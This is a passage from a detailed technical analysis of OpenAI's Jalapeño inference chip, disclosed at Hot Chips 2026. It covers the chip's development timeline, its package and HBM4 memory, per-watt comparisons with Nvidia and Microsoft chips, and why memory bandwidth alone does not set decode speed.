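# The architecture of OpenAI's Jalapeño inference chip, as disclosed at Hot Chips 2026

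## What Jalapeño is and how a language model is served

Jalapeño is the first chip that OpenAI has designed. It is an inference chip, which means it runs trained language models to produce answers. OpenAI still uses hardware from Nvidia and others for training, the computation that sets a model's internal numbers. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, and his colleagues Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary described the design on 25 August 2026 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference where companies explain how their new processors work. The programme lists their talk as "You Can Just Build Things … Chips".

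Four companies worked on the chip. OpenAI did the core design. Broadcom turned that design into silicon that a factory can make, and it supplies the network switches. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, provides the boards and racks, and Fortune (2026) reported that it also makes the servers. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by the chip teardown firm TechInsights. OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in October 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build Its Own AI Chip* reported that OpenAI was responsible for design and architecture and Broadcom for manufacturing and deployment, under an agreement covering 10 gigawatts of computing capacity.

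The chip got its name and first public showing on 24 June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that engineering samples were running in its labs at their intended clock speed and power. Their workloads included the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. OpenAI gave no figures, but promised performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art" and a later technical report. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* fairly criticized the companies for not disclosing performance targets, clock speed or memory configuration. The August talk filled most of those gaps. It described a 700-watt package with 216 GiB of fast memory beside the processor, and reported benchmark results on three models.

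As of August, OpenAI planned to start deploying Jalapeño in small numbers by the end of 2026. Axios reported in June, in *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), that Broadcom expected commercial use at Microsoft and other partners by year-end, while OpenAI expected large-scale deployment in 2027.

Nearly everything known about Jalapeño comes directly or indirectly from OpenAI. The company has published several posts, and Ho has given interviews. The slides reached the public through reporters in the hall, mainly through ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covered them one by one during the session. The full presentation was not yet out when Latent Space's *Hot Chips* (2026) rounded up the reactions. Analysts from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs the public benchmark InferenceX, watched the benchmark run at OpenAI's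 lab. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) state in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and that the analysts verified the runs in person but did not put the chip through their full suite.

Outsiders have inferred the rest. TechInsights worked out the type of matrix unit from OpenAI's patents, and Tom's Hardware estimated the size of the main die from a photograph, using the memory packages around it for scale. But a patent shows what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what it built, and Tom's Hardware itself called the photograph poor. Independent testing is unlikely to settle these points soon, because Ho told Axios in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* that OpenAI has no plans to offer the chip to anyone else.

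### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months to develop, and SemiAnalysis says about 16. Ben Lorica, who interviewed Ho for a podcast shortly after the conference, mentions in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (2026) that he had also heard 19. The figures count from different starting points, but all end at tape-out, when the designers release the finished layout for manufacture. Shan and colleagues date tape-out to November 2025.

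Shan and colleagues date the start of the project to its first hiring, in mid-2024. According to ServeTheHome's report of the talk, the nine months run from the first RTL, or register-transfer-level code, in which engineers describe what a circuit does on each tick of its clock. Since tape-out was in November 2025, that work began around February 2025. But OpenAI's timeline slide shows an architecture concept in late 2024, so the team had already been thinking about the chip for some months. When OpenAI wrote in June of nine months from "initial design" to tape-out, "initial design" must have meant the first RTL rather than the first idea. The 19-month figure would put the start at around April 2024, and may be counted from an earlier hire.

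An older Tom's Hardware report dates OpenAI's in-house silicon team to mid-2023 or earlier, at least a year before the start date SemiAnalysis gives. The two dates could both be right if the early team was exploring options. Ho told Lorica that OpenAI's leaders had talked to many start-ups before they approached him.

Tom's Hardware puts the usual time to develop an ASIC (an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip for one kind of job) from scratch at a year and a half to two years. That includes the concept stage, so the comparable figure for Jalapeño is between 12 and 16 months, not nine. That is still quick, especially for a first chip, but the saving is between two months and a year. OpenAI credits its own AI models with part of the saving. Tom's Hardware also points to Broadcom's practice of reusing circuit blocks from one customer's chip to the next.

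Shan and colleagues count nine months from tape-out in November 2025 to the August results, a period separate from the design time but easy to confuse with it. Only three of those months were spent bringing up the silicon. The timeline slide shows Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with three months of bring-up before August unless those three months cover only part of the lab work.

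### From prompt to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The model itself is a much larger collection of numbers called weights, which are set during training and arranged as matrices in a stack of layers. To produce one token of output, the chip multiplies vectors by the matrices of each layer in turn, then computes a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one and appends it to the text, and the chip starts again at the first layer.

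Each layer also contains an attention step, in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. The layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. It multiplies a new token's query vector by all the earlier keys to determine how much of each earlier value goes into the result. The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the chip stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token, and each user's conversation has its own.

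A request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, roughly the size used in OpenAI's benchmark runs, goes through two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip already has the whole prompt, so it can process all 8,000 tokens through the layers together. Prefill fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. The second phase, decode, produces the other 999 tokens, with one pass through the model for each. These passes must run one after another because each needs the token that the previous one produced. In every pass, the chip must fetch the weights from memory again, along with the user's entire KV cache.

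OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes prefill as compute-intensive and decode as constrained more by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the processor. Both phases use the same matrices, but the chip does more calculations with each number it fetches during prefill.

### Arithmetic intensity

Engineers call that ratio arithmetic intensity:

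$$\text{arithmetic intensity} = \frac{\text{arithmetic operations performed}}{\text{bytes moved to and from memory}}$$

A weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, it takes up 33.6 megabytes. For a single token, the chip uses every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. That makes 134 million operations for 33.6 million bytes, an intensity of 4 operations per byte.

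When the chip multiplies 1,000 tokens by the same matrix together, it does a thousand times as much arithmetic, or 134 billion operations, but still fetches the weights only once. It also moves the tokens' input and output vectors, which add about 8 megabytes at 4 bits per number. The intensity is therefore roughly 3,200 operations per byte.

ServeTheHome reported that Jalapeño's peak rates are 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 15.4 trillion bytes of memory traffic per second, or about 870 operations for each byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of any work that needs fewer operations per byte than that, and arithmetic limits the rest. At peak rates, the single token needs 2.2 microseconds to fetch the weights and a hundredth of a microsecond for the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. The 1,000 tokens need 2.7 microseconds of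 memory traffic and 10 of arithmetic, so a thousand times the work takes less than five times as long. No real program reaches the peak rates, but the proportions hold well enough to explain why prefill suits a chip with a lot of arithmetic capacity and why decode for one user leaves most of that capacity idle.

The standard remedy is batching, in which the chip decodes for many users at once so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. For the matrix above, the time spent on arithmetic would match the time spent fetching weights at a little over 200 simultaneous users. Batching doesn't reduce KV cache traffic in the same way, because each user has a separate cache and a pass for 200 users must fetch 200 of them. With long conversations, the caches can take up more memory than the weights, and adding users then increases memory traffic almost in proportion.

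Batching helps even less with mixture-of-experts models, and all three models OpenAI ran for its August results are of this kind. In such a model, many of the layers hold a large number of alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion weights can then answer with as little arithmetic as a far smaller one, but the tokens in a batch are spread across the experts. If a layer has 256 experts and each token uses 8, a batch of 1,000 tokens sends only about 31 to each expert on average, and the intensity for that expert's weights drops from the thousands to about 125, well under Jalapeño's 870. The experts of a big model also sit on different chips, so the vectors have to travel to them and back at every such layer. This traffic comes in bursts, and the arithmetic units have to wait for it to arrive.

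### Speculative decoding

With speculative decoding, a large model can produce more than one token per pass. A small draft model, which needs little compute, guesses the next several tokens one after another. The large model then processes all the guesses in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt, and computes the token it would have produced at each position. In the simplest version, the software keeps the guesses before the first one that differs from the large model's choice, replaces that guess with the large model's token, and discards the rest, so the output is the same as the large model would have produced on its own.

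OpenAI's example at Hot Chips had seven turns of the draft model and one pass of the large one, for up to eight tokens. The eighth comes free: if all seven guesses hold, the large model has also computed the token that follows them. In the worst case the first guess fails and the pass yields one token, no better than ordinary decoding. If each guess has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the expected yield is

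$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^7 = \frac{1-p^8}{1-p}$$

which for a draft model that is right four times in five comes to about 4.2 tokens per large pass. That is before the cost of drafting, but it is in line with the three- to fivefold reduction in cost per token that Shan and colleagues give for the technique. Jalapeño's published results do not use it yet.

Checking eight tokens at once also raises arithmetic intensity, because the chip uses each fetched weight, and each entry of the user's KV cache, for eight tokens instead of one. Drafting, by contrast, is limited mainly by fixed delays, because the draft model is so small that its arithmetic and memory traffic take little time. These delays come from starting a computation, confirming that all the cores have finished a step, and passing the result along. They occur seven times in a row before the large model can begin. Shan and colleagues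 add that if the draft model and the large model run on different machines, communication between them can cancel out the time saved by guessing.

OpenAI therefore counts three regimes in one request. Arithmetic limits prefill, latency limits drafting, and memory bandwidth and bursts of expert traffic together limit the large model's checking passes. Jalapeño is supposed to handle all three on the same chips.

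### Time to last token and tokens per joule

A chip with three different bottlenecks can look good or bad depending on the metric. At Hot Chips, OpenAI presented two metrics as the ones that matter. Time to last token is the delay between sending a request and having the complete answer. Tokens per joule is the amount of output per unit of energy.

Time to last token takes in every phase. For an answer of $n$ tokens it is

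$$T_{\text{last}} = T_{\text{first}} + (n-1)\times T_{\text{between}}$$

where $T_{\text{first}}$ covers waiting and prefill, and $T_{\text{between}}$ is the average time between tokens during decode. The more familiar time to first token leaves decode out altogether, and a system can score well on it and then deliver the answer at a crawl. With a first token after 0.2 seconds and 2 milliseconds for each one after that, a 1,000-token answer takes 2.2 seconds, nearly all of it decode. A person reading along might not mind a slower stream. An AI agent that must finish one step before starting the next does mind, so to speak, because fifty such calls in sequence add up to 110 seconds. OpenAI gives this compounding of delays as a reason for measuring at a matched user experience.

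Tokens per joule is the same quantity as tokens per second per watt, since a watt is one joule per second. OpenAI prefers it to throughput per chip because, as Shan and colleagues report, the company is shorter of electric power than of money or floor space. Chips can arrive long before a new grid connection does. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, tokens per joule determines the total output, and the number of chips needed is secondary. OpenAI is not alone in favouring this measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the Computex 2026 trade show that with one gigawatt of power available, throughput per watt determines revenue.

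Comparing throughput per watt does make Jalapeño look better, though. Throughput per chip favours large, power-hungry packages, and by that measure Nvidia's GB300, rated at 1,400 watts to Jalapeño's 700, leads by 20 to 25 per cent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*. An operator with spare power and a fixed number of slots could reasonably prefer the GB300. The published per-watt comparisons also use each package's rated power rather than measured energy, so they only approximate tokens per joule.

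Batch size, the number of users served in one pass, is the main control over the tradeoff between speed and energy use. A larger batch uses less energy per token but slows each user's output. As a simplified example, suppose that memory traffic alone determines speed, that fetching a model's weights takes 100 units of time and fetching each user's KV cache takes one, and that the chip draws constant power. One pass for $B$ users then takes $100 + B$ units and produces $B$ tokens.

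| Users in the batch | Time between tokens for each user | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 110 | 11 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 |

Increasing the batch from one user to 100 doubles each user's wait and cuts the energy per token by a factor of 50. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the wait by another 5.5 and cuts the energy per token by less than half. The energy per token cannot fall below one unit at any batch size, because each user has a separate KV cache.

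Batch size is one of several settings an operator can change, along with others such as the number of chips that share one model. Each combination of settings gives a point on a plot of latency against energy per token. The points that no other point beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, the curve of the best available trade-offs. OpenAI compares systems along this whole curve rather than at a single setting. This is the sound approach because an operator running overnight batch jobs and one serving programmers who want quick responses will choose different points on the same chip.

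The curve also explains why the ratios in OpenAI's results vary so much. Near its fastest setting, a system serves very few users and uses much more energy per token, so a rival that can match that speed with a fuller batch delivers far more throughput per kilowatt. On the model DeepSeek R1, OpenAI reports that Jalapeño delivers about 1.7 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt when each system runs at its most efficient, and about 104 times when both run at the GB300's fastest speed per user.

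## The package: compute die, memory stacks and I/O chiplet

The 700-watt rating applies to Jalapeño's package, a module that combines several pieces of silicon, called dies, on one base. A die that does only part of a larger chip's work is called a chiplet. In OpenAI's June photographs, Tom's Hardware could make out one large compute die, six memory modules, a smaller chiplet that probably handled input and output (I/O), and two dummy dies, which are blank pieces of silicon for structural support. In later reports, Shan and colleagues also describe a single compute die and a separate I/O chiplet, and TechRadar also counts six memory stacks.

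TSMC makes the compute die on its N3P process and the I/O chiplet on N3E. Both are 3-nanometre processes, but N3P is newer and has somewhat faster, more efficient transistors. The compute die benefits most from these because it does all the arithmetic. The I/O chiplet mainly drives signals along wires that leave the package, to other Jalapeños and the host computer. Better transistors help such circuits little, which is probably why the I/O chiplet uses the cheaper process.

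TSMC joins the pieces with CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. The package needs this wiring because each memory stack has 2,048 data connections to the compute die. TSMC attaches the dies while the interposers are still part of one wafer, then cuts the wafer up and mounts each assembly on a substrate, a small board that brings in power and takes signals out. According to Shan and colleagues, the design OpenAI taped out in November 2025 was for the whole CoWoS package, not just the compute die. Nvidia had reached the same point a month earlier with Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell generation that includes the GB300.

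### One large die

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a mask, and the machine can expose only 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. This limits a single die to 858 square millimetres, known as the reticle limit. Tom's Hardware estimates from the photograph that Jalapeño's compute die measures 25.46 by 33 millimetres, or about 840 square millimetres, assuming the memory modules are 10.975 millimetres square. Shan and colleagues also call the die reticle-sized.

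Jalapeño has a single large compute die, as does Microsoft's inference chip Maia 200. In April 2026, *ISSCC 2026*, a review of a circuit-design conference (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), described Maia 200 as the last major accelerator with stacked memory still using this design. The others had moved to two, four or eight compute dies per package.

Tom's Hardware suggested that OpenAI chose one die to reduce latency. That is plausible, because a signal crossing between dies has to pass through extra circuits at both ends. Using one die would save little power. Microsoft has built a link between dies that uses about 0.33 picojoules per bit, according to figures from Ahmad and colleagues. If half of Jalapeño's memory traffic crossed such a link at full speed, the link would use about 20 watts, or 3 per cent of the package's power rating.

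The layout also seems to follow Maia 200's, at least for the memory. Microsoft placed three memory stacks along each long side of its die and the links to other chips along the short sides. On Jalapeño, three 10.975-millimetre stacks in a row would measure 32.9 millimetres, almost the same as the die's long side, so six stacks would fill both long sides. OpenAI moved the links to other chips onto the I/O chiplet, which leaves more of the main die for arithmetic, although the main die still needs a connection to the chiplet.

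### Six stacks of HBM4

Ordinary memory chips sit some distance from the processor and connect to it through a limited number of long wires. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up much less room because its dies are stacked. *Predict before you read*, an online explainer, describes a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, as twelve to sixteen memory dies on a base die that holds control circuits, with tens of thousands of vertical wires running through the silicon. The stack sits right beside the processor, so the wires between them can be short and very numerous.

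Samsung's HBM4 stack, which Ahmad and colleagues describe in detail, has twelve memory dies and holds 36 gigabytes. Six of these stacks hold 216 gigabytes, which matches OpenAI's figure for the package. Memory makers count in powers of two, so these gigabytes are strictly gibibytes (GiB). 216 GiB is about 232 billion bytes.

The bandwidth is the number of stacks times the data pins on each, times the speed of each pin:

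$$6 \times 2{,}048 \times 10\ \text{Gb/s} = 122{,}880\ \text{Gb/s} \approx 15.4\ \text{TB/s}$$

The last step divides by eight to convert bits to bytes. Shan and colleagues inferred the pin speed from the total that OpenAI published.

Ten gigabits per second is faster than the standard requires. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, specified up to 8 gigabits per second per pin and 2 terabytes per second per stack in its HBM4 announcement on Business Wire. Six stacks at that speed would deliver 12.3 terabytes per second, so OpenAI runs its memory about a quarter faster than the standard. (Ahmad and colleagues give the standard's limit as 6.4 gigabits. That can't be right, because it would yield only 1.6 terabytes per second per stack, and they quote 2 themselves.)

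Shan and colleagues think Samsung is the likely supplier, and Asia Business Daily's *Will Memory Shortages Worsen?* mentioned reports that OpenAI planned to use Samsung's HBM4. If so, the memory can run faster than the chip needs. Samsung's stack reached 11 gigabits per second per pin with its core voltage below one volt, and 13 at a higher voltage. Samsung achieved these speeds partly by making the base die on a 4-nanometre process meant for processors, instead of the memory process used in earlier generations, and by quadrupling the number of vertical wires. It also added a circuit that measures and corrects small timing differences between the parts of the stack, which alone raised the speed from 7.8 to 9.4 gigabits per second. Supply may be a harder problem than speed, because only about half the output of Samsung's newest memory process was usable in 2025, though Ahmad and colleagues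 note a gradual improvement since.

### The published specifications

ServeTheHome described the specification slide that OpenAI showed at Hot Chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds the 8-bit rate and the clock speeds. One PFLOP/s is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. MXFP4 and MXFP8 are number formats with 4 and 8 bits per value.

| Property | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
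| Peak arithmetic, MXFP4 | 13.4 PFLOP/s | ServeTheHome, from the slide |
| Peak arithmetic, MXFP8 | 3.4 PFLOP/s | Tom's Hardware |
| Memory capacity | 216 GiB | ServeTheHome, from the slide |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | ServeTheHome, from the slide |
| Package power rating | 700 W | OpenAI |
| Highest sustained power in tests | 550 W | OpenAI |
| Clock speed | 1.70 GHz, with 1.80 GHz planned | Tom's Hardware |

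The 4-bit arithmetic rate is 3.9 times the 8-bit rate, or exactly four times if the 8-bit figure is 3.35 rounded up. This gap is unusually wide, since halving the number of bits only doubles the rate on many chips, including Maia 200. The 8-bit figure comes only from Tom's Hardware. ServeTheHome's account of the slide gives just the 4-bit rate, which it labels "mxfp4 by mxfp4".

A factor of four makes engineering sense. A binary multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of the numbers cuts the circuitry to about a quarter. Reiner Pope of the chip start-up MatX made this argument in a talk summarized in Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up*. He argued that 4-bit arithmetic should run four times as fast as 8-bit in the same area, and that Nvidia's older Blackwell chips fell short because they ran it only twice as fast. The B300,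 the processor in the GB300, runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit.

In "MXFP4 by MXFP4", both numbers in each multiplication have 4 bits. A model may work with 4-bit weights but need 8 bits for the vectors multiplied by them, so the chip may not reach its headline rate. With 8 bits on both sides, Jalapeño's arithmetic limit falls from about 870 operations per byte of memory traffic to about 220. Prefill would then take up to four times as long, while decode for a few users would still be limited by memory bandwidth.

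### A0 and B0

Chip companies label each version of a chip with a letter and a number. By convention, A0 is the first version manufactured, a new number marks a change to the wiring only, and a new letter marks a change to the transistors. OpenAI gathered all its published results on A0. In August, TSMC was still manufacturing the revised version, B0.

Shan and colleagues attribute the 13.4 PFLOP/s to B0, which was still in the factory when they wrote. They expected it to deliver about 25 per cent more performance per watt than A0. If it does, work that draws 550 watts on A0 would draw about 440 on B0 at the same speed.

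The planned clock increase can't account for much of the improvement. Going from 1.70 to 1.80 gigahertz adds 6 per cent to the peak rate, and a faster clock usually requires a higher voltage, so each operation uses more energy. Most of the improvement must therefore come from circuit changes that OpenAI has not described.

It is also unclear which clock speed the 13.4 PFLOP/s figure assumes. If it assumes B0's 1.80 gigahertz, A0 at 1.70 has a peak of about 12.7. If it assumes 1.70, B0 could reach 14.2. Neither speed gives a round number of operations for each of the chip's 64 core slices, the partitions that share out its arithmetic. At 1.70 gigahertz, each slice would perform about 61,600 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Designers tend to size such units in powers of two, and the nearest, 65,536, gives 13.4 PFLOP/s at 1.60 gigahertz. OpenAI may have quoted the peak at a conservative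 clock speed, but this is guesswork from round numbers. The uncertainty is about 10 per cent either way, too little to affect the comparison with most other chips.

### Using partly faulty chips

A die as large as Jalapeño's is hard to make without a flaw. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and a bigger die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model, the share of dies with no defect is

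$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ the average number of defects per unit of area. With an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 43 per cent of 8.4-square-centimetre dies would be perfect. For dies half that size the share would be 66 per cent, which is one reason why other companies split their processors up.

A company can still use many of the imperfect dies if the design lets it switch off the damaged part. Jalapeño allows this, a technique known as yield harvesting, for both cores and memory channels, according to Shan and colleagues. The manufacturer tests every core and disables any that fail. If each die in the example could tolerate one defect, the usable share would rise from 43 to 79 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because a defect in circuitry that all the cores depend on can still ruin the whole die.

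Nobody outside the project has reported how many spare cores the die has. It may contain more than 64 core slices, of which 64 must work, or OpenAI may accept some chips with fewer working slices. At 1.70 gigahertz, 60 slices of 65,536 steps each would also give 13.4 PFLOP/s, which is weak evidence for a design with four spare slices.

HBM4 divides each stack into 32 channels that the processor can use independently, so six stacks have 192. The published capacity and bandwidth account for all of them, so there seem to be no spares. A package with one dead channel would lose about 1.1 GiB of capacity and 80 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Harvesting at this level probably means that OpenAI uses such packages slightly below specification. That is easier for a company that uses its own chips than for one that has to sell them to the specifications on a data sheet. But it complicates the software,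 which has to place a model's weights across memories of different sizes.

### Peak rates per watt

OpenAI compared Jalapeño mainly with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues argue that Rubin is a fairer comparison because it also uses HBM4 and was starting to reach customers in August. Maia 200 is also a useful comparison because Microsoft built it for the same purpose and in nearly the same form.

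Maia 200's power and bandwidth figures come from *silicon signal*, a personal web page that tracks AI chips. For the GB300, Tom's Hardware gives 15 PFLOP/s and 576 terabytes per second for a rack of 72, or 8 terabytes per second each. Rubin has two compute dies, and Shan and colleagues put each at 17.5 PFLOP/s and between 900 and 1,150 watts, depending on the configuration. Rubin's bandwidth in the table is calculated from eight 36-gigabyte stacks at the 9.6 gigabits per second per pin that they report.

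| Chip | Rated power | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per watt | Peak 4-bit arithmetic | Arithmetic per watt | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | 700 W | 15.4 TB/s | 22.0 GB/s | 13.4 PFLOP/s | 19.1 TFLOP/s | 870 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 8.0 TB/s | 5.7 GB/s | 15 PFLOP/s | 10.7 TFLOP/s | 1,880 |
| Rubin, low power | 1,800 W | 19.7 TB/s | 10.9 GB/s | 35 PFLOP/s | 19.4 TFLOP/s | 1,780 |
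| Rubin, high power | 2,300 W | 19.7 TB/s | 8.5 GB/s | 35 PFLOP/s | 15.2 TFLOP/s | 1,780 |
| Maia 200 | 750 W | 7.0 TB/s | 9.3 GB/s | 10 PFLOP/s | 13.3 TFLOP/s | 1,430 |

Jalapeño has nearly four times the GB300's bandwidth per watt and twice Rubin's at Rubin's lower power setting. Rubin would need about 40 terabytes per second at 1,800 watts to match Jalapeño, so the lead does not depend on the exact speed of Nvidia's memory. Jalapeño is ahead because OpenAI gave it about half as much arithmetic capacity per byte of bandwidth as Nvidia gave its chips (last column). This saves the power that extra arithmetic units would use, and most of those units would be idle during decode.

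The chips are closer in arithmetic per watt. Shan and colleagues rank Jalapeño highest and call the low-power Rubin comparable, but their own figures put Rubin slightly ahead. That assumes Rubin keeps its full peak rate at 1,800 watts, which it may not on a reduced power budget. *silicon signal* lists a higher rate for Rubin, about 50 PFLOP/s, which would put it ahead at either power setting. The rate of 17.5 PFLOP/s per die is a better match for Jalapeño's because it is dense, meaning that it excludes gains from shortcuts such as skipping zeros. Ahmad and colleagues consider Microsoft's claims about Maia 200's arithmetic per watt dubious, so its true figure may be lower than the table suggests.

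The order changes with 8-bit numbers. Jalapeño reaches 4.9 TFLOP/s per watt, and Maia 200, at 5 PFLOP/s, reaches 6.7. The GB300 reaches about 3.6 if, as Pope says, its 8-bit rate is a third of its 4-bit rate. Tom's Hardware lists twice that 8-bit rate, apparently with zeros skipped. Jalapeño's arithmetic efficiency therefore depends on models that run well in 4 bits, but it keeps its bandwidth advantage either way.

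Much of that bandwidth comes from using HBM4. Maia 200 has the same number of memory stacks and the same capacity as Jalapeño, with a compute die of the same class and a similar power rating, but it uses the previous generation, HBM3E, which has half as many data pins per stack. Doubling the pins would raise Maia 200's bandwidth from 7 to 14 terabytes per second, within 10 per cent of Jalapeño's. OpenAI deserves credit for adopting HBM4 ahead of Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, but its competitors can buy the same parts.

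### The patent for 20 memory stacks

An OpenAI patent published on 2 April 2026, according to PC Gamer (2026), describes a far larger package than Jalapeño's. It covers a method of connecting memory stacks that do not sit next to the compute die, and one of its drawings shows 20 stacks around a single compute chiplet. The drawing could easily be mistaken for Jalapeño because OpenAI was testing its first chip in the lab at around that time.

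Mujtaba explains in *OpenAI Patent Reveals Custom AI Chip With 20 HBM Stacks* that the JEDEC standard allows only about 6 millimetres of wire between a memory stack and the circuits that receive its signals. Each stack must therefore touch the edge of the compute die, and no more can be added once the edge is full. In its patent, OpenAI proposes embedding small dies, called logic bridges, in the base of the package. Unlike plain wiring, a logic bridge contains circuits that can pass a signal on at full strength. This extends the reach to 16 millimetres, so more stacks could sit behind those at the edge. A logic bridge can also hold the memory controller for its stack.

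Jalapeño does not need a 20-stack package. Its six stacks fit along the edges of the compute die, and conventional packages already hold up to eight. The published capacity also rules out the larger design, because 216 GiB divided among 20 stacks would be less than 11 GiB each, under a third of what Samsung's HBM4 stack holds. Twenty full stacks at Jalapeño's pin speed would provide 720 GiB and 51 terabytes per second. Asia Business Daily points out that the heat from so many stacks in a small space would be an obstacle.

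The patent could still describe a later chip. Mujtaba suggests that OpenAI might build it with Intel's packaging technology, which also uses small bridges, but TSMC has an equivalent. Ahmad and colleagues describe a TSMC test package with active circuits in its bridges and a layout that appears to have room for 12 HBM4 stacks. However, OpenAI's stated plans suggest otherwise. According to ServeTheHome, its roadmap for the next two generations emphasizes getting more out of a system's existing memory bandwidth rather than adding more.

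## Why memory bandwidth alone does not set the speed

Decode rereads the weights for every token, so memory bandwidth limits how fast any one user can receive tokens. At Hot Chips, OpenAI argued that real systems run far below this limit because data and signals take time to travel. It therefore wants to get more out of existing bandwidth.

The conclusion holds up well. The ceiling itself is rough, though, and the evidence from GPUs supports some of OpenAI's explanations better than others.

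### The ceiling

Without speculative decoding, the ceiling is

$$\text{tokens per second per user} \le \frac{\text{total memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per pass}}$$

A trillion 4-bit weights take up 0.5 terabytes. A rack of 128 Jalapeños has a total bandwidth of 128 × 15.4, or 1,971 terabytes per second, enough to read all the weights about 3,900 times a second. Tom's Hardware calculated just over 2,000 reads per second because it used OpenAI's rounded figure of "more than" one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) per second, about half the rack's peak. ServeTheHome reported that OpenAI's slide showed a range of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user.

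OpenAI did not explain the lower end of the range. The simplest guess is that OpenAI assumed 8-bit weights, which take up a full terabyte, though heavy KV cache traffic would have the same effect. The MXFP4 format also needs slightly more than 4 bits per weight because every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale factor. This lowers the 3,900 to about 3,700. OpenAI's range is therefore two to four times too low for the chip's published bandwidth, and real systems fall further short than the slide suggests.

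The slide's other range, 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per second with speculative decoding, assumes five tokens per pass. Reaching those speeds with seven guesses per pass would require the draft model to be right about 86 per cent of the time and drafting to take no time.

These figures assume that 128 chips share the weights evenly and read them simultaneously. On 32 chips, the ceiling for the same model drops from 3,900 to about 990. Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño configurations that split a model across 8 and 32 chips, and comparing their speeds with the 128-chip ceiling would exaggerate the shortfall. But operators often keep the group small because communication takes longer among more chips, so latency also accounts for part of that difference.

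### Mixture-of-experts models and long contexts

OpenAI's first premise, that decode reads the weights for every token, is not quite true of mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few experts for each token. In another SemiAnalysis article, *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) calculate the effect for GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, one token needs about 21 gigabytes of weights. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, with a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, could in theory serve one user 3,047 tokens per second. If they had to read all 372 gigabytes for each token, the limit would be 172 tokens per second.

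A speed ceiling based on reading the whole model for each token is therefore far too low for a single user. At 21 gigabytes per token, a Jalapeño rack's ceiling would be about 94,000 tokens per second, far above the rate of any existing system. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, because bandwidth explains even less of the delay than the slide implies.

The whole-model figure becomes accurate as the batch grows. Suppose each token uses 8 of 256 experts and the choices are independent and evenly spread. A batch of $n$ tokens then uses this share of the experts in a layer:

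$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{256}\right)^n$$

That is 3 per cent for one token, 22 per cent for eight, 64 per cent for 32 and 96 per cent for 100. OpenAI's ceiling therefore applies better to a busy server than to a single user who wants the fastest possible answer.

The same formula weakens the case for using speculative decoding to save bandwidth, because checking eight tokens for one user takes about seven times as many experts as producing one token. In *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning inference chips"), zartbot, an engineer who blogs in Chinese, points out that a mixture-of-experts model can lose most of its weight reuse this way. Real routers favour some experts over others, so the loss is probably smaller than the formula suggests. Speculative decoding also still replaces several passes with one, which avoids the fixed delays of the extra passes.

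Long contexts lower the ceiling because they enlarge the KV cache. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research division, calculate that one user of Llama 3 405B with a 64,000-token context needs a 15.75-gigabyte cache. 32 such users need 504 gigabytes of cache, compared with 377 for the weights, so the ceiling is less than half of what the weights alone would allow. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache. By the study's figures, it needs only about 4.3 gigabytes per user at 128,000 tokens, so it would take about 145 users for the caches to match the weights in size.

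OpenAI's benchmark runs use 8,000-token prompts. At that length, DeepSeek's cache takes up less than 0.3 gigabytes per user, which is far too little to explain why systems with only a few users fall short of the ceiling.

### How much bandwidth GPUs actually use

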